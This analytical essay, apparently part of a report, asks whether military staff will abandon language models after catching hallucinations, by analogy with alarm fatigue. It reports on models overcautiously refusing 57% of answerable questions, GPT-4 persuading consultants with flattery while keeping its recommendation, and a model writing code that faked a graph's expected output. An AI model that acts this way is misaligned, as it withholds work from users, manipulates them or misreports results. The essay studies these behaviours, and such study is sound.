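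Lynch had no coding experience and wanted Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to write the whole program from his descriptions. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, he began with very ambitious plans for an application that would recognize targets, manage battlefield communications and support autonomous strikes. But the chatbots often changed parts of the code unrelated to his request. He learned to divide problems into small parts and steer conversations back to the subject, and he spent most of the project finding the chatbots' limits and working around them.

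Those limits and a lack of time led Lynch to reduce the project to an application that analyzes tactical maps and drafts planning documents. His expectations fell considerably, but he kept using the models to the end and found them helpful as tutors. He noticed that they were inaccurate on topics he knew well. Niss's ratings of how likable, human and intelligent each system seemed varied less for Claude than for ChatGPT.

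Lynch's decision to give up the targeting part was closer to calibration than to disuse, since a novice with three months and these chatbots probably couldn't have built safe targeting software. But he trusted the finished application too much in one respect. He believed that it processed users' documents on his own computer, when it actually sent them to a Gemini model for analysis. With a sensitive map, that mistake could do more harm than an invented citation. He had caught errors on familiar subjects but missed one in software, which he was only beginning to learn. Similarly, when the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were unsure of the answer, they followed a model they had reason to distrust.

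One volunteer can't show what most service members would do. Lynch had an expert mentor and a project to finish, and helped write the study. Someone less interested might have quit after the first week of broken code.

The headquarters of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has narrowed its use of language models in a similar way. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, its staff had to summarize many more meetings and tried to generate the summaries from audio recordings. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said a year later that the summaries had not helped because their readers disagreed about what was important, according to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*.

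The command still used a language model on its secret network to write code. Moore thought this worked well because programmers quickly notice when code fails, and a failure does little harm. For long documents, the staff stopped expecting a finished summary and had the model direct them to the passage they needed. Moore did not blame hallucinations for these choices, but they are what one would expect if people keep using a model where its output is easy to check. They also suggest that a staff can drop one task without dropping the program.

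### Warnings of distrust and of dependence

Service members' first reactions to GenAI.mil were mixed. DefenseScoop interviewed people about a week after the launch. Most were anonymous, and they are not a representative sample, but several described what they had done themselves.

The clearest refusal came from a senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit, who would not use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for. This leader was already skeptical of AI and objected to the lack of training. The refusal did not follow a series of errors, so it was not a cry-wolf effect. It may last longer than a refusal based on experience, because someone who never logs in won't see the models improve.

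A reservist who did try the portal used it to draft 60-day training plans. The results were acceptable but lacked the military's official terms and contained some "AI slop". The reservist still expected it to save time in future. An infantry corporal had used it to write whole sets of standard procedures, and said it covered points he had not considered. His superiors praised the work, but he warned that everything the model wrote needed checking.

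Captain Jonathan Nicholson argued in a 2025 paper, which Air University summarizes, that language models are prone to hallucination and that the military should pause wide deployment until researchers have dealt with such problems. Heier, a developer adapting a mission-debriefing tool for Air Force pilots, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that pilots would adopt the tool only if they trusted it, and that hallucinations made it harder to trust. Both claims are plausible, but neither describes users who have stopped using a language model.

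Others fear that service members will trust language models too much. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, said that officers must be able to criticize AI output so that they are "not fooled by a sort of false presentation of things", according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at an Army leadership center, warns in an essay for the Modern War Institute that soldiers may accept confident answers without checking and gradually lose the habit of thinking for themselves. Hay admits that nobody knows how much this will happen in Army units under combat stress, and wants the Army to run experiments at its training centers.

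Hay also describes an incentive to follow the model. A commander who is wrong may look reckless if he trusted his own judgment, but if he followed an AI recommendation, he can say he used the most advanced tool available. Kim and colleagues' course-planning experiment suggests this defense may be limited, since participants lost trust in the human adviser even when an AI helped correct the mistake. Which incentive is stronger in a headquarters probably depends on whether the commander ordered the staff to use the model.

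The two sets of warnings could both be right about different people. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, suggests in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that senior leaders may have more confidence in language models because their subordinates deal with most of the hallucinations. Burke quotes Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a conference that "Chat and I are really close lately". If Burke is right, the leaders with the most power to withdraw the model learn less about its errors than their subordinates do.

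Burke also thinks that some soldiers would rather have no performance feedback than feedback written by AI, even if it were valid. That would be disuse by the reader, and usage logs would not show it, because the officer who generated the feedback would still be counted as a satisfied daily user.

### The lack of a documented case

No public survey, audit or exercise report seems to document service members giving up a language model because it hallucinated. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel measured reactions to individual recommendations, not whether participants gave up a model. Some exercises and tests come closer to documenting this.

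In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force had crews match weapons to targets with and without AI software. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all ten were usable. Claude's example of the kind of mistake was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. But a crew that could check each plan in about 95 seconds would finish all ten within the human team's 16 minutes, so abandoning the software over such errors could well be disuse.

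The officers drew no such conclusion. The general wanted people to keep checking the plans. Colonel Christopher Cannon told Breaking Defense that, in an experiment in the same program, the machine's errors were "on par with human error". Both helped run the program and had reason to present it favorably, and neither described how the crews' trust changed over the exercise.

The War Zone also mentions a pilot who, during earlier tests in fighter jets, switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight, convinced that it would endanger him. The assistant was not a language model. Like the Air Force leader who declined to log in, the pilot seems to have distrusted the AI from the start.

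A British test found low use of a language model for a different reason. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) had ten people protect a simulated site from intruders and other threats. A language model suggested the next step in half of the sessions. Its suggestions were credible, but participants seldom engaged with it and did not deal with threats any better or faster. Reading the suggestions distracted them, so they rated the system as less usable and less trustworthy, especially when there were many threats.

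The researchers also saw hallucinations, but the distraction better explains why people used the model so little. Unlike a chatbot that waits for a question, it generated a new suggestion whenever the situation changed, which drew people's attention. All ten participants worked for the company that built the system and none had military experience, so the test is weak evidence about soldiers.

Disuse could easily go unrecorded. A former senior military official told Defense One that the Pentagon may not have set up any monitoring of how the models affect their users, because it was in such a hurry to deploy them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with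 department's ambitions*, 2026). The GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

The GAO notes that the Defense Department is also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies have to submit. In June 2026, the department's inspector general announced a new evaluation in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). Its stated purpose is to check progress on earlier recommendations about AI policy and procedures, so evaluators probably won't ask officers whether they still use a language model for work in which they once caught it making an error.

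## Where advice differs from an alarm

No public record shows whether officers stop using a language model after catching its errors, so the prediction that they will rests on the analogy with alarms. The analogy's first premise, that false alarms make people respond less to later true ones, has reasonable support. The other premises are that hallucinations are errors of a similar kind, that military users will notice them, and that these users will then use the model less than its accuracy warrants. Some differences between advice and alarms strengthen these other premises, and some weaken them.

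### Matching hallucinations to false alarms and misses

An alarm can go wrong in only two ways, by sounding when it shouldn't or staying silent when it should sound, but a written answer can go wrong in more. Suppose an officer asks a model whether an armored company can cross the river at a particular town.

| Error in the answer | Example | Closest alarm error | Likely effect if the officer finds out |
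|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A second bridge that doesn't exist | False alarm | Less willing to act on what the model states |
| Omission | No mention of a report of damage to the bridge | Miss | Less willing to assume that an answer is complete |
| True but useless statement | A reminder to check the weather | Nuisance alarm | Skims the answer or stops reading |
| Invented reassurance | A made-up inspection that found the bridge sound | None | Doubts both the answer and its completeness |

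Invented facts and omissions fit alarm theory fairly well. A model that declines doubtful questions will invent less and leave out more, much as raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Useless statements fit too. *Trust Calibration*, an entry in a personal wiki, applies the cry-wolf analogy to them, arguing that operators who get many generic answers stop evaluating them and then overlook an important one. The entry offers no data, but the idea is plausible.

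A language model's omissions are probably harder to discover than an alarm's misses, because a fire that a detector missed will usually become obvious. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients, notes that a reader can find an omission only by recognizing what is absent. If a model's summary leaves out a report that a bridge is damaged, the officer who reads it has no reason to trust the model less, at least until a tank reaches the bridge and the crew finds the damage.

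The comparison with alarms breaks down when a language model invents reassurance. A silent alarm gives no reasons for doing nothing, but a model can supply them. An officer who accepts a model's false assurance that a bridge is sound is both following a recommendation and deciding not to check further. This combines compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (taking no action when there is no warning), which Meyer separated for alarms.

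Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, describe a doctoral student who received false reassurance from a language model. The student had used the model to write code for a graph, and the graph stayed the same whatever data went in because the model had written a function that generated the output the student wanted to see. The student had accepted the code without noticing. The equivalent in an alarm would be a green light wired to the battery instead of the sensor. After this and another failure, the student used the model only as a last resort, after programming forums and Google Scholar. False reassurance may therefore damage trust more than an ordinary invented fact does, but only after someone discovers it.

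Treating a chatbot as a kind of alarm also raises a more general problem. Researchers often classify automation by the step of human work it takes over, which can be filtering information, assessing a situation, recommending an action or carrying it out. Pak and colleagues argue that a chatbot doesn't fit any single step because it automates conversation. Most alarm experiments tested aids that assess a situation, so their results should transfer best when an officer asks a model for an assessment ("Is this route clear?") and less well when the officer asks for a draft order.

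### Errors that stay hidden

Unlike most false alarms, a hallucination stays hidden until someone checks the particular statement, and even specialists often don't. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and most of these were from 2025. Specialists in the field that produces language models wrote and reviewed these papers.

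*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared papers from four major conferences in 2021 and 2025. Up to 6% of published papers at some of the conferences cited nonexistent works, and according to the study, today's reviewers are unlikely to catch these citations. Some authors may have copied a false reference from a database such as Google Scholar without using a model themselves. Studies like this one also count only the errors that survived. To predict a loss of trust, one would need to know how many invented references authors found and deleted before submission.

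Jones and colleagues give several reasons why users seldom learn that a model was wrong. People mostly ask about things they don't know, and the outcome may arrive months later and have many causes. If a river crossing goes badly, the staff may never trace the failure to one sentence in a brief.

The third premise is still partly right. Of the 36 graduate students whom Viana and colleagues interviewed, 35 described hallucinations as a risk of using the models. Regular users evidently learn that errors occur, but they are much less likely to learn how often, because they see only the errors they catch. If a model is wrong in 13% of its answers and an officer catches one error in five, the officer sees errors in fewer than 3% of answers. That officer will probably trust the model too much despite having caught several errors.

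The errors that people catch are also probably not typical. More than half of the respondents who had noticed hallucinations told Ryser and colleagues that they recognized them by the content's poor quality. An invented detail in a well-written paragraph would pass that test. Unnoticed errors therefore make disuse less likely and misuse more likely, which is probably the most important difference between a hallucination and a false alarm.

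### Stopping is easy, and so is stopping only in part

A nurse who distrusts a monitor still hears its alarms and may discover that some are right. If an officer distrusts a language model and stops asking it questions, the officer gets no further evidence of its reliability. Denrell's hot stove effect should therefore be stronger for requested advice than for most alarms, and disuse should last longer once it begins. Disuse should also be harder for a headquarters to detect, because a log can record ignored alarms but not questions that nobody asked.

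Operators silence alarms that are usually false because even an ignored alarm takes attention. A chatbot doesn't distract officers who aren't using it, so they have less reason to give it up completely and can keep it available for the tasks it does well.

Viana and colleagues report that 22 of the 36 graduate students had stopped using language models for particular tasks while keeping them for others, and only one abstained entirely. One student stopped asking for research papers after getting too many fake ones, but still used a model for writing. The students all came from one American university, and 17 of them mentioned institutional demand as a reason to continue. The Pentagon also expects its staff to use language models, so that pressure is not necessarily a reason to doubt the comparison with military staff.

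An officer who distrusts a model can also keep using it but rely on it less. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) distinguishes consulting an AI system, where the user gets suggestions but keeps the decision, from delegating to it, where the user lets its answer stand. An officer who used to send the model's briefs with few changes might now ask it only for an outline. The number of requests could stay the same even though the officer trusts the model less.

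When advice arrives unrequested, as prescribing alerts do, this difference from an alarm largely disappears. If a headquarters adds automatic suggestions to every document, its staff will probably treat them more as doctors treat those alerts.

### Keeping part of an answer

A two-page brief may contain dozens of claims, and a reader can delete one and keep the rest, whereas a siren conveys a single claim that people either believe or don't. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, a respondent who had ChatGPT shorten texts reported that when the result was poor, they discarded it or would "only use parts of it".

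Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in which language models drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians needed to edit nearly all of the drafts, and the drafts did not consistently save time. In the trials with real patients, few clinicians adopted them. Being able to keep part of an answer helps little if fixing the rest takes too long.

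Advice that makes more claims is also more likely to contain at least one error. Suppose a brief contains 20 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one brief in three contains an error.

An officer who works through a draft brief line by line may see a very good tool, while a commander who rejects a whole brief for a single invented fact sees one that fails a third of the time. This difference between advice and an alarm therefore reduces disuse among people who can tell which statements to remove, but could increase it among those who can't.

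### When checking costs as much as the work

A controller can check a conflict alert by looking at the radar screen. The effort needed to check a brief varies much more, because it depends on the individual statements. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests how readily models give in to users who push a wrong answer, treats the difficulty of checking as a property of each claim, not of the task. A reader can catch a wrong fact by looking it up, but some questions have no answer that anyone can verify. In the river-crossing brief, the officer can look up a number from a manual in a minute. Checking the depth of the ford may require a patrol, and nobody can confirm beforehand that the enemy will defend the far bank.

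*VEX-Bench* (2026) had language models write articles containing misinformation, then compared the cost of generating them with the cost of checking them with an automated fact-checker. An article by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost about 1.4 cents to generate and 17.9 cents to check, or 13 times as much. The ratio was similar for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and above 100 for two very cheap models. Eighteen cents is trivial compared with the cost of an officer's time, so the ratio wouldn't stop a headquarters from using an automated checker. Checking by hand is the greater concern, because a person has to do the same searches more slowly.

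Checking is often worthwhile. According to *For the record*, review by a person reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. But the student who gave up asking for research papers had calculated that sorting through the fakes would take "as much time or more" than finding real ones. If so, giving up was sensible and does not count as disuse.

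When a language model's advice takes a lot of effort to check, officers will probably use the model less, but much of that reduction will be justified. Some officers will instead use the advice without checking it, which is misuse.

### Arguing with the source

A user who doubts a language model's advice can ask it to explain, which isn't possible with a siren, and the reply may be convincing whether or not it is true. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model instructed to persuade talked 42% of students out of a correct answer in conversation, compared with 17% for a one-line hint.

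Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 for an ordinary work task, deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it typically responded with more supporting statistics. When they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and a wider range of arguments, but kept its original conclusion.

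The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both objections are reasonable, because newer models may respond differently to a challenge, and a model that kept to its recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong if several brands were defensible choices.

Still, an officer who doubts a load limit and asks the model whether it is sure has not really checked the limit, because the answer comes from the same source as the figure. If the answer persuades the officer, it can remove a doubt that would otherwise have led them to the manual, which makes disuse of the model less likely.

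### New models and old distrust

A barracks may keep the same fire alarm for twenty years, so what people learn about it stays true. But language models change every few months, so an officer's distrust of the current model can easily be based on an earlier one.

It is unclear whether distrust carries over to a new model. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites work by Longoni and others, who found that one AI's failure affected people's opinions of other AIs more than one person's failure affected their opinions of other people. An officer who caught Gemini inventing a manual may therefore trust ChatGPT less too. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting a system even after an update made it worse, and another in which just telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. So distrust might fade when the portal announces a new version,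 even if that version is no better.

Users may also notice unannounced changes. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions discussions on Reddit about apparent changes in GitHub Copilot's suggestions, and a backlash against updates to the companion chatbot Replika. People who complain online are presumably reacting to changes they dislike, so these examples are poor evidence that a former user would notice an improvement.

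A new model can harm even a user whose trust was well calibrated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls an update compatible with a user only if the new model is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old model was right. Suppose an officer has learned that a model handles unit abbreviations well and bridge classifications badly. Its replacement handles bridges well and makes fewer errors overall, but gets some abbreviations wrong. The officer will keep checking the bridge classifications unnecessarily and will accept the wrong abbreviations. Frequent replacement can therefore cause both disuse and misuse in the same person.

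### A model that scans reports for rare events

Most of these differences disappear when a staff uses a model as a detector. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using language models to search each day's news reports for a kind of event that occurs on about one day in 1,000. Kucharski assumes the model has a 1% chance of getting a day wrong, either by missing a real event or by reporting one that didn't happen.

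The model then flags a real event on 0.099% of days and an invented one on 0.999% of days, so about ten flags in eleven are false. For a single kind of event, that is about four flags a year, with a true one roughly every three years. A staff watching for 500 such events would get five or six flags a day, including a true one roughly every two days. Kucharski warns that constant human checking would soon reduce the model's productivity benefits.

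The 1% figure is the weakest part of the example. It comes from a test of how often models add false details when they summarize short documents, which is a different error from reporting a coup that never happened. If the rate of false flags were 0.1%, about half of the flags would be true. The example also counts a missed event as a hallucination, although an omission is more like an alarm failing to sound. But even at a lower rate of false flags, most flags would be false if the event were rare enough.

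Software that checks for hallucinations has the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools, including language models, that flag false entries in lists of references. When false entries are rare, a smaller share of the flags is correct. The paper concludes that using a language model for this task is worthwhile only where false entries are common or where people screen the flags afterward. If a headquarters installed such a checker to catch invented manuals, its staff would probably develop alarm fatigue from the false flags.

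For models used in this way, the evidence on alarms applies almost directly. The model sends a flag unprompted, with a single claim, and an analyst who opens the original report can usually see at once whether that claim is false. The analyst should keep opening the reports as long as catching a real event is worth more than the time spent checking about ten false flags. Preparations for a missile launch easily meet that test, so ignoring those flags would be disuse, but a minor change in a trade ministry may not.

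### Ten briefs and the eleventh

Drafting a brief is a different use from raising an alarm. Suppose a model drafts ten briefs for an officer over a month, and two contain an invented detail. One cites a manual that doesn't exist, which the officer discovers by looking for it. The other gives an invented load limit for a bridge, which nobody checks, so the officer knows about only one of the two errors.

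If briefs were like alarms, the officer would have discovered both errors and would know that two in ten briefs were bad. An officer who matched their use of the model to its record, as most of the students in Bliss and colleagues' experiment did with alarms, would have about a one-in-five chance of writing the eleventh brief by hand. Schuler's pooled results imply a weaker effect. Compared with a perfect record, a fall of 20 percentage points in predictive value would reduce unchecked acceptance by about 14 points and increase checking by about 10, which leaves a rise of only about 4 points in ignoring the model. Even the evidence on alarms therefore predicts a larger rise in checking than in disuse.

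If advice differs from an alarm, the one error that the officer found is what matters. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a single error may change very little. The study used a betting game to test how trust responds to mistakes. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated level of confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers beforehand.

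The researchers varied how many wrong answers the AI gave with high stated confidence. One such answer lowered later bets by about half a cent, which could easily be chance. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and participants who had seen five were still betting 5.3 cents on average after the fortieth question, compared with 6.8 cents for those who had seen none. The bets measure trust in the AI only indirectly, because they also reflect participants' confidence in their own judgment of it. Participants learned of every error immediately, which should have made them lose trust faster than an officer who finds half of the errors.

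On this account, the officer will ask for the eleventh brief and look up every manual it cites, but won't check the bridge figures. If the risk of invented material is still two in ten, split evenly between citations and figures, there is a 10% chance that the officer catches an invented manual and a 10% chance that an invented figure reaches the commander.

| | If briefs are like alarms | If advice is different |
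|---|---|---|
| Errors the officer knows about | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of using the model for the eleventh brief | About 80% to 96% | Close to 100% |
| What the officer checks | More of the whole brief | The citations |
| Most likely mistake | Writing by hand when the model would have saved time | Passing on an invented figure |

The two accounts differ less if someone finds the other error. Suppose the commander sends a brief back with the load limit circled. The officer now knows that two briefs in ten were bad, as they would with an alarm, and has also learned that checking citations wasn't enough. Officers like this would be the best to study, because if even they kept using the model, that would be strong evidence against the prediction of disuse.

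### Whether one error discredits the whole channel

Defenders of the analogy can reasonably reply that people may not judge a source by counting its errors. An intelligence officer who catches an informant inventing one meeting doubts all the informant's earlier reports, because they came from someone who was willing to make things up. A citation of an invented manual might have the same effect. It shows that the model can produce convincing citations to sources that don't exist, so the citations an officer hasn't checked become less credible too. One such discovery could end the use of the model, even after many good briefs.

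Some people do react this way. One respondent to a survey by Ryser and colleagues, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, read its single example of a hallucination and wrote, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether." Biswas and colleagues also cite a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

Experiments have found that distrust spreads, but only partly. In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues put the confidently wrong answers in only one type of question, either mathematics or trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, a little over half as much.

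Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next. If distrust spreads to the same extent, an officer who rated the model's citations 50 points lower would rate its summaries about 15 points lower. The participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a single error should have a limited effect. Changing estimates this slowly would also delay users' return to a model that had improved.

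A model that invents a citation also differs from an informant who lies about one meeting. The informant has a motive that probably applies to other meetings, whereas the model has no such motive and may still summarize a supplied report accurately. After finding one fake citation, a user can reasonably distrust all of the model's citations, but has less reason to distrust its summaries as much.

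The defenders' reply is strongest where one person decides whether everyone else may use the model. A commander who finds that the model invented a load limit in a brief can forbid a whole staff of forty officers to use it. They all stop at once, including some who had never seen it make a mistake and some who had learned which of its statements to check.

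## Measures to restore response and their equivalents for language models

A commander who bans a model because of one bad brief does roughly what the FAA did on Guam, where it eliminated useful warnings along with nuisance ones. Engineers and hospitals have also tried milder remedies for alarms that people ignore. Most of these remedies have an equivalent for language models, but all have a drawback, which is often more misses.

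### Fewer alarms and fewer answers

The most common remedy in hospitals is to loosen the limits at which a monitor sounds, or to make it wait a few seconds first. A medical intensive-care unit did both to its blood-oxygen alarm in 2016, according to *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates how many alarms such changes could remove:

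| Alarm | Change of limit | Cut from new limit | Cut from 10-second delay | Cut from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

These figures are upper bounds, because some of the readings would also have gone on to cross the new limit. In an earlier survey, anesthesiologists on average considered 86 mmHg and 48 beats a minute reasonable limits, so the looser settings would not trigger an alarm for some patients whom doctors want to know about.

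Fewer false alarms can make the remaining alarms much more believable. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 60 intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that were true rose from about 20% to 50%. But the number of true alarms also nearly doubled, which a manual can't easily explain, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period. However, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that changing the monitors' settings and teaching the nurses about them was not enough to relieve alarm fatigue.

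*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial in Melbourne, gives better evidence about the effects of reducing alarms. It studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Earlier research had found that 52% of these alarms were false. The researchers randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or stop their use of the alarms, starting on staggered dates. Hospital representatives had decided beforehand that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days.

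Wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the upper confidence limit was 2.00, just inside the margin. For wards told to stop using alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out a harmful increase. Compliance was poor, and the wards told to stop had no alarms in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Pu and colleagues measured falls but not how fast nurses answered the remaining alarms. The trial therefore suggests that hospitals can remove some alarms with little increase in falls, but it does not show whether nurses then respond better to the rest.

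A language model can likewise decline to answer when it is unsure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with answers from an AI system. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

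Participants did not consider the system's remaining answers more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so the system that declined was no more accurate when it did answer. Nahar and colleagues take the result to mean that users don't read refusals as a sign of caution, but participants were right not to trust the system more. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would need to learn which answers were true to notice a real improvement.

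The equivalent of a miss is a refusal to answer a question the model could have answered correctly. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it gave, but refused 57% of the answerable questions. An officer who gets no answer more than half the time will probably look elsewhere, so too much caution could cause the disuse it was supposed to prevent.

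### Graded alerts and stated confidence

An alarm with several levels lets operators distinguish a probable threat from a possible one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these alarms, called likelihood alarms, in 1988. In most later tests, people made better decisions with them than with ordinary alarms, although Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit for the student pilots they tested.

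A later experiment, in the same simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used, compared graded alarms with a simple change of threshold. Sixty students decided whether to repair containers, 30% of which were faulty, without being able to check the alarm. One group had a lenient alarm that was right 43% of the time, and most answered only some of its alerts. Another group had an alarm with three levels of alert, which were right 88%, 50% and 18% of the time. Of the 14 people analyzed in this group, 10 ignored nearly all the lowest-level alerts. This group distinguished faulty containers from good ones better than the group with the lenient alarm did.

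A single strict alarm, which was right 69% of the time, did better still. Participants answered all of its alerts and overlooked fewer faults than any other group. The alarm itself missed more faults than the lenient one (the experiment's figures imply about 8 of 30, compared with about 1). But a participant who answered only 43% of the lenient alarm's alerts would overlook 17 or 18. Raising an alarm's threshold can therefore reduce the total number of faults missed, if people would otherwise ignore many alerts. This advantage should shrink or disappear where operators can check the alerts.

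A model can state its confidence in an answer or highlight the words it is least sure of. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on such measures. In experiments by Steyvers and others, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the model's explanations matched its internal confidence.

Highlighting did less well in an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson. They gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates, and tested whether it helped to highlight uncertain words, show a permanent disclaimer, or only imply the answer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but generally did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow. Some participants became more confident after choosing badly. If a measure makes people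 reject good advice along with bad, it replaces some misuse with disuse.

Stated confidence is also useful only if it is accurate. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, several wrong answers with high stated confidence were enough to lower people's later bets. The experiment with graded alarms suggests that officers may also simplify the scale. Most of the students ignored the lowest level of alert, although 18% of those alerts were true. An officer who similarly ignores everything below "high confidence" will discard many correct answers.

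### Raw data and linked sources

Letting operators check the data behind an alarm had a much larger effect in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. When only 10% of alarms were true and there was no way to check them, participants answered about 16% of them by the second session. In the next experiment, participants could open an image of the container, which took about eight seconds. None ignored nearly all the alarms, and when 10% of alarms were true, participants made the right decision after 98% of them.

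Checking the alarms took time. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants who could check them completed about 19% fewer orders in their other task than those who could not (60.5 against 74.7). When the experimenters added a third task, 3 of the 12 people whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored more than nine in ten of them. This last result may be the most relevant to staff officers, who are often busy.

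The equivalent for a language model is a link from each statement to the passage that supports it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large controlled experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, probably because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation only makes it seem more complete.

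Links to sources help only if staff open them. In the *PaperTrail* experiment, matching claims to evidence did not significantly change people's reliance on the model. An officer who sees a link under every sentence may assume that the sources say what the model claims. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a paper by a US Air Force officer, recommends research into a standard score for how well a model's statements can be traced to their sources. Such a score could help a headquarters choose a model, but staff would still need time to read the sources.

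### Practice with known errors

Trainers can also show operators an alarm's errors and explain their causes, in the hope of a "reversal of the cry-wolf effect", a phrase from the title of a 1995 paper by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller. But practice doesn't necessarily make people respond more. Manzey and colleagues' participants completed 100 practice trials, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then estimated how often the alarm erred. Their estimates were usually close, and the experimenters also told them the true figures. Participants with the 10% alarm then ignored most of its alerts because they knew how bad it was. Practice should restore response only where people have underrated a good aid.

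Knowing what kinds of errors to expect may help more than knowing only that errors occur. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and others gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and that this helped them detect errors in three tasks. General explanations are riskier, because Dzindolet and colleagues found that they can also raise trust in a poor aid.

People with general training in AI are also still vulnerable to its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Some received accurate suggestions and others received suggestions with serious errors, and the second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done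 worse without it.

A headquarters could give its officers practice on briefs in which trainers already know every error. The set would have to be fairly large. If 13% of a model's answers are wrong, about one officer in 16 would see no errors in a random sample of 20, and might leave the course trusting the model too much. Trainers could plant extra errors, but they would then have to tell officers the true error rate to avoid creating the distrust they were trying to prevent. They would also have to repeat the exercise whenever the model changed.

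### Notices that accompany every answer

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, which is in effect an alarm that never stops. It accompanies every answer, right or wrong, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100% and its sensitivity (d′) is zero. If 13% of answers are wrong, the notice is right 13% of the time, which is the same error rate a user should expect without the notice. Like the evacuation order in Rigos and colleagues' model that is issued whatever the sensors show, the notice gives no information to people who already know that models make errors.

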